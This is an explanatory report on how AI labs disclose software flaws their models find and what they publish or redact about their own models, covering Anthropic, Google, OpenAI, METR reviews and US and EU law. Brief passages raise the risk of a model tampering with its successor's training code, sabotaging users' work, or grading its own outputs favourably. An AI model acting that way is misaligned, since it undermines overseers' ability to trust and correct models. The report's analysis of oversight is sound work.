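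3. The maintainer writes and releases a fix. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
4. Anthropic discloses the flaw when a fix comes out or when time runs out, whichever is sooner. The limit is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others, and seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.
5. Anthropic usually waits 30 days after a fix before it publishes the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
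6. The flaw may get a CVE number, which is its entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The entry or the maintainer's own notice can credit the finder.

Anthropic's disclosure deadline remains 90 days until 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports Anthropic's view that the old deadline was based on the assumptions that people fixed flaws at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw.

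### The Mythos Preview announcement

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could secure their software first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe only a few, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

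Anthropic disclosed much more about its process than labs usually do about how a proof was produced, and none of these details would lead an attacker to a particular flaw. It named the model and gave the gist of the prompt, which was little more than a request to find a security flaw in the program. It also explained the harness, in which each agent started from a different file, the files Claude had ranked most likely to contain flaws came first, and a final agent filtered out trivial findings. It reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000.

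The number of flaws was harder to check. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed only 198 reports by hand, and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its count of thousands of serious flaws from this small set. Carlini and colleagues had said they couldn't be certain about the rest. How Anthropic chose the sample matters more than its size. It sent reviewers the bugs it had ranked as most severe, so the 198 may have been more convincing than the average finding.

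### How a hash stands in for a hidden report

Anthropic also published 15 hashes of reports and test programs that it was keeping private. Hoskinson later did the same with the lattice paper's title.

Suppose a researcher writes, "PhotoBox has a memory error at line 210." A hash function turns this sentence into a string of letters and digits that begins, say, 7c1e. The researcher publishes the string and keeps the sentence private. Once PhotoBox's developers have fixed the error, the researcher publishes the sentence, and anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the published string. If the researcher had changed 210 to 211, the strings would not match.

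Nobody can calculate the sentence from its hash, but somebody might guess it, as somebody did with Hoskinson's. An attacker who suspected a memory error in PhotoBox could try the same sentence with every line number, and a laptop would test 10,000 in a moment. The researcher can prevent this by hashing a long random value along with the report and revealing both later.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each of its more recent hashes, and a random value isn't among them, though adding one would take almost no effort. Most of the reports are probably safe without one, because a guesser would need the exact wording of the description, the technical details and the steps for reproducing the flaw. But Anthropic enters "null" for anything it didn't know or chose not to include, so a sparse report would be easier to guess.

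A matching hash proves that the document existed when the hash was published, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that the hidden files "could be empty". The researcher's sentence about PhotoBox would match its hash even if line 210 had no flaw. A hash also can't show that a flaw is serious, or that a model found it without human help. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found almost all of the flaws with no human intervention after the first prompt, but a report written entirely by a person would produce an equally valid hash. Even the full report might not show whether a model found the flaw without help, because the fields that Anthropic lists don't include the model's name or an account of what people did.

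The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated the hash or first listed it. Anyone who wants to prove when a report existed needs a copy of the list that somebody else saved at the time.

### How many flaws Anthropic has revealed

Anthropic promised to replace each of the original 15 hashes with the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In mid-July, about 100 days after the announcement, all 15 hashes were still in Anthropic's post.

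By then it had also started a public dashboard for the flaws its models find in open-source software. The first figures come from a mailing-list message on Openwall (2026), and the later ones from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

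These percentages can't be compared directly with April's figure of less than 1%, which was a share of everything the model had found. The November figure is still below 2% when measured against all 37,966 candidate flaws that Claude models had produced. Some candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, so the patched share of real flaws must be somewhat higher.

The dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 hashes, and Anthropic reveals the details behind them in stages. Before it reports a flaw, readers see only the hash and a date. After the report, they also see when the model found the flaw and the severity ratings from Claude and any outside reviewer. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. In November, the public CVE records and GitHub advisories on the dashboard covered about 100 separate flaws, or 2% of those reported. The number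 revealed may be higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

When Anthropic withdraws a finding, it leaves the hash in the ledger, so it can't quietly erase a mistake. But it adds only findings that it has reported or plans to report to the ledger, which leaves out most of the candidates.

In June, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "fishy" that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and he called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. A shortage of people partly explains the low number of patches. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. According to its May update, quoted on longform.social, some maintainers had also asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic couldn't safely release all the details Schneier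 wanted, because publishing those of unpatched flaws would have exposed the people who use the software.

Outsiders can't check a hash against its report until the report is published, though, and Anthropic has been flexible about its deadlines for publishing. In November it gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The extension probably protected users, but it also made outsiders wait longer to check Anthropic's claims.

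Anthropic's largest count of flaws has the least public evidence behind it. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic's ledger covers only its own work on open-source software. Until May, partners also had to keep their findings within the programme, according to Quartz (2026). The total for Mozilla, one of the partners, is easier to trust because Mozilla fixed the flaws itself. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

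### How many of the reports were valid

Outside security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) to be real flaws. Anthropic calls this rate only one proxy for impact. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code can't normally be reached. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most severe.

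Most of the flaws maintainers received hadn't gone through this review. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly and warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues said contractors were validating every report before Anthropic sent it, though they expected this might eventually have to change.

Claude's severity ratings are less reliable for the flaws it rates critical. The firms agreed exactly with Claude on 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170 and rated the other 132 lower. Anthropic says this is because the firms consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have. Even so, a count of critical flaws based on Claude's ratings would be much too high.

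Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, got many false positives from Mythos Preview, especially in programs written in C and C++, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Carlini and colleagues say that memory errors, which are typical of those languages, are particularly easy to confirm because a standard tool detects them when the program runs. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic's harness lets the model run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real, whereas Cloudflare complained about speculative findings that nobody had verified. A model's accuracy therefore depends a good deal on the harness and on how much its findings are filtered before they are counted.

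A reported flaw can be real but already known. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found several cases in the ledger where a patch seemed to have come out before Anthropic reported the problem. In one case AISLE, a rival AI security company, had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic also had to lower three of its totals in November, mainly because many of its reported flaws duplicated its own findings.

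### Google's Big Sleep

Google names a product soon after reporting a hidden flaw in it. Its bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, is a collaboration between Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws. Willis (2025) announced that Big Sleep and Project Zero would try a new first step, publishing the name of the company or project that received the report, the product, the date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. In August 2025 Google listed 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, in software such as the Redis database. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the list rated each flaw's impact but withheld the details because the maintainers hadn't fixed the flaws yet.

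An outsider can check a notice like Google's by asking the maintainer whether the report arrived and whether the flaw was real. Nobody can do that with one of Anthropic's hashes, because it doesn't identify the project. But attackers can learn from Google's notice which product to search, and the notice doesn't commit Google to what the report said. A lab could publish both a name and a hash if it thought the hint to attackers was harmless.

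Big Sleep initially followed Project Zero's deadlines at the time, which allowed 90 days for a fix and, if the fix came in time, another 30 for users to install it. Project Zero replaced these deadlines with a simpler rule in November 2026 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The announcement doesn't mention Big Sleep, so it's unclear whether the agent's reports will follow the same schedule.

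| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | None |
| Wait between a fix and full details | Usually 30 days | No set wait | No set wait |
| What the public sees first | A hash and a date | The product, its maker and the date | Usually nothing |

Silvanovich dropped the extra 30 days because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so further secrecy mainly gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still thinks the wait is worthwhile. Google's threat researchers found attackers exploiting one AI-found flaw within four days of its disclosure, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). This supports Silvanovich's point about speed but doesn't show whether withholding the full details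 would have slowed the attackers.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadlines. A security engineer reviews each report, and OpenAI usually goes public only with the maintainer's consent, but may do so without it if the maintainer doesn't act. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that AI would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Google and Anthropic have since drawn the opposite conclusion from this trend, because attackers can use AI to find the same bugs. Without a deadline, outsiders may never be able to check what OpenAI says its systems have found.

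### Credit for the AI

The labs mostly credit a named system or a family of models, without the version. *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI* (Paganini, 2025) credits the agent Big Sleep with finding a serious flaw in Google's browser, but readers can't tell from that name which Gemini model it was running. OpenAI's standard credit is "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", which includes the name of its security agent, and its policy also allows it to name particular people, systems or agents. Anthropic's dashboard combines the findings of Mythos Preview with those of other Claude models, so readers can't tell from the totals how much better Mythos Preview is than the older models.

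CVE records have no standard tag for AI. Google's researchers told Help Net Security that public data undercount AI-found flaws for this reason, and also because cloud companies fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. The researchers had to work out which flaws AI had probably found. Half of these could let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this difference largely reflects what people choose to examine with AI. If records named the model and harness, they could test that explanation by comparing different systems on the same software.

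### What maintainers ask of people who report flaws

AI labs want credit for their models' discoveries, but people who report security flaws in the hope of a reward may prefer to hide that a chatbot wrote the report. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, began requiring people who reported flaws to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions. Stenberg was tired of plausible reports about flaws that didn't exist, which took his volunteers far longer to disprove than they took to generate.

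Google, which pays outsiders to report flaws in its products, has seen similar changes. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and an average report three times as long. Google has responded partly by publishing more of the good reports. Those submitted from December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 will become public automatically, no sooner than 30 days after a fix, so that people and AI agents can learn from them.

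A declaration of AI use gives a maintainer reason to read a report sceptically, but it doesn't show whether the report was prepared carefully. Evidence that the flaw can be reproduced is a better sign of care. The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs is therefore useful, because it requires an AI assistant that can't reproduce a bug to say so. Curl's follow-up questions serve a similar purpose.

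Maintainers need time to deal with even accurate reports, and the labs are about to give them less. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that under Project Zero's new policy, maintainers are eventually "just going to burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, and will supply a patch where it can. It may also give 14 extra days to a maintainer who is making progress. But maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by November, so unless they get much faster, shorter deadlines will lead labs to publish more flaws before anyone has fixed them.

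## What labs report, and may redact, about their own models

A lab may never want to publish how it built its own models, whereas it can publish the details of a flaw in someone else's software once the maintainer has fixed it. Labs describe their models in system cards, which accompany a release, and in risk reports, which assess the dangers of a lab's models as a group, including some unreleased ones. Labs now use their existing models to build new ones, so a reader would also look in these documents for what the existing models contributed.

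### Models that help build models

Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. Although Anthropic had already made that figure public, its August risk report used the vaguer phrase "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither description separates code that trains or tests models from code for other uses, such as Anthropic's website. Someone worried that a model could tamper with its successor would care most about the training code and how much of it a person had read.

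Anthropic is less precise about training data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. It doesn't name those models or give an amount, so those models could be older versions of Claude or another company's products. The same page does name ClaudeBot, the program that collects text from websites, and explains how site owners can block it. In November, the commentator Zvi found no meaningful change in this part of the next card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

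OpenAI and Google have published scattered examples of their models helping with model development. When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini, had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, cutting training time by 1%. Both examples come from announcements, for which labs naturally pick their best examples. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, lists AI-generated data as an ingredient but, like Anthropic's, doesn't name the model that generated it.

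Models also help test other models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on an earlier card, Zvi complained that most of the card was Claude evaluating Claude. This saves a lot of labour, but a model might miss faults it shares with the one it is grading, or favour answers that resemble its own. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on "self-recognition bias", so Anthropic is at least aware of the second problem.

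Claude also reviews the documents. The Mythos 5.1 card includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar one. Labelling the model's opinion and printing it separately discloses that contribution well, but it doesn't show how much of the surrounding text a model drafted.

The most detailed account of how AI speeds up a lab's research comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. It spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's scores on a capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth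 in computing power had not caused it.

In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with a lab progressing about twice as fast, unless the work that AI speeds up is a small part of what limits research. METR had itself warned in May that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

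METR referred to the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic supplied these labels, which differ from its internal codenames. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, Zvi used the labels to connect it with Model 3 and point out that METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

### Size, training and test details

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size), architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Labs usually defend such omissions by citing competition. Anthropic has used two criteria for redacting its risk reports. In the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic explained that it had removed text that would directly increase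 the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic itself judges how much the public would benefit under the second criterion.

The risk of misuse is most clearly a reason to redact tests of dangerous abilities, since a detailed biology test could also serve as instructions. But labs can report results without the questions, and the cards contain many such results. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the biology teams' submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have crossed its next danger threshold. Publishing that score wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, so preventing misuse is a poor explanation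 for leaving it out. Anthropic may not have set one, since Zvi thinks the company gathers the data and then decides largely by feel.

It can also matter when a lab wrote its tests, because a model is more likely to do well on a test that its developers already had in mind when they trained it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and six days later it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had constructed after training. It also clarified how one test related to the Hugging Face break-in, and warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. OpenAI recorded these changes in a log at the top of the card.

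### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares companies' disclosures on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it after release. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives the reasoning for each point. For example, Anthropic earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out, but none for its disclosure about the use of customers' data in training.

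| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | 14 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 |

The average score rose in 2024, then fell from 58 to 41 in 2025. That drop overstates the decline because several open developers with high scores dropped out of the 2025 edition and four secretive companies joined. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, partly because the researchers changed the indicators. Meta's and Mistral's scores fell much further than that change seems likely to explain.

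The index gives at least as much credit for openness about data, computing and labour as for openness about danger, so a lab can publish a 200-page safety assessment and still score below 50. The researchers check whether a company has answered a question, but they usually have no access to the records behind the answer, so a point doesn't show that the disclosure is true.

### What American law lets labs remove

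California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement. It doesn't require them to disclose a model's size or which models helped build it. California's separate training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it.

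SB 53 lets a developer redact these documents where necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets;
- to protect its cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions long after the release, but the developer doesn't automatically send the full text to anyone. (The state's Office of Emergency Services does receive regular summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally.)

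The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why the duty to explain is useful. It includes the entry "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The entry doesn't give the appendix's subject, and readers can't estimate its original length because the next appendix begins on the same page. A short description, such as "methods for detecting stolen weights, removed because thieves could use them", would let outsiders judge whether the reason was good. "Commercially sensitive material" would satisfy fewer people, though California's exception for trade secrets is broad enough that it might allow a developer to give that explanation.

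New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's wording closely, so it also lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets or public safety and requires them to keep the full version. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could notice if a developer had cut a passage because it was embarrassing, which a reader of the public version could only suspect.

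### What the EU asks for, and from whom

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to disclose different facts about the same model to different readers.

| Reader | What the lab must provide |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training content |
| Companies that build products on the model | Its abilities and limits, architecture, number of parameters and input formats, and some information about training data |
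| The EU's AI Office, on request | All of these, plus the training methods, design choices, computing power, energy use and test results |

The AI Office can therefore obtain most of what *Behold Mythos!* lists as undisclosed. Officials must keep the information confidential, and a lab can also invoke trade secrets to withhold information from the companies that build on its model.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives "Not applicable" under "Model dependencies". That field is only for models that a company has adapted from an existing one, so the entry doesn't mean that no other model had a part in making Opus 5. The EU's template has a separate section for AI-generated training data, where providers must name the models that produced it if those models are on the market. System cards usually reveal less. However, the duties generally begin when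 a lab puts a model on the EU market, so they don't cover an internal model that has proved a theorem but never gone on sale.

Article 50 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, also covers AI-generated text. An organization that uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform people about a matter of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated. Disclosure isn't required if people have reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

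Most papers from AI labs would qualify for that exception, because staff review them and the lab takes responsibility for them. A paper about an obscure problem in algebra might not count as a matter of public interest anyway, though one about a weakness in encryption probably would. OpenAI's October manuscripts are a less clear case, since the company released about half of them without full verification. But it had already announced that a model wrote them, and Article 50 requires nothing more, so a lab can comply without naming the model or mentioning a prompt.

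### One sentence in a public and a private report

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August risk report, and an important passage about the speed-up from AI differed between them. In the public version, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

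The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI research. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Neither fact would have done much to help a rival build a better model. Marking where words had been removed wouldn't have solved the problem, because readers would not have guessed that the missing words were less confident than the ones that remained. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development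 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic was more open about the uncertainty in November. According to Zvi, the card for Mythos 5.2 gives an estimate of 1.88 for the acceleration in progress, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, and reports that 32 of 100 repeated calculations came out at 2 or more. Anthropic still judged that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research, which Zvi considers indefensible on those numbers. His argument isn't quite conclusive, because 1.88 measures acceleration from all causes, while the threshold concerns only AI's contribution, which should be smaller. But METR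 thought AI accounted for most of the change, so Anthropic had little reason to be confident in its judgment.

The day after it released the model, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock market launch to tell investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, so the card and the filing can both be accurate. Someone who read only the card could still have got the wrong impression.

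### Reviewers who see the full text

Anthropic discloses some unflattering facts that the law doesn't require it to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report, a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought slightly better of the company after reading the report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which only someone who has seen the full text can check.

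METR has several times reviewed reports with access to the text redacted from the public versions. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) also had an unredacted copy when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. According to a later METR document, the public version lacked five passages, and Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

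Access has also led to criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought its sample, framing and questions were too weak to show much about the overall level of risk.

A lab's contract with its reviewer determines how much of this the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Under those terms, a lab could suppress a hostile review, and outsiders might never know it existed.

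METR had better terms for its long study of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

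Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That would worsen the danger METR was studying. This is a good reason to hide a training technique, but it applies less obviously to estimates of how fast Anthropic is progressing. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

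This secrecy does more harm when the evidence is unclear. Most readers could reasonably take METR's word on a simple fact, such as whether a test took place. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it.

OpenAI has redacted less from at least one METR study. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that either, but the list gives them a better idea of what to ask for.

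| Who is checking | What they can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether a lab's published statements agree with one another | Whether a summary fairly represents the private evidence |
| A confidential reviewer | Whether the public version matches the full one, and whether the redactions are justified | Records the lab doesn't share |
| The EU's AI Office | Documents it demands, and the model itself | Work by models outside the Act's scope |

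Confidential review is a poor replacement for publication when many readers could help find problems. Zvi, for example, found the tension between Anthropic's card and its stock market filing by comparing public documents. Confidential review works much better for the August report, because METR could tell that the public wording was misleading only after seeing the private wording.

METR accepts no payment for these reviews, which protects it from one kind of pressure, but AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them. It also depends on companies inviting it, whereas the AI Office, as a regulator, has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies that refuse. Officials who find a misleading passage can't simply publish the evidence, though, because they are bound by the confidentiality rules that make labs willing to share their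 secrets.
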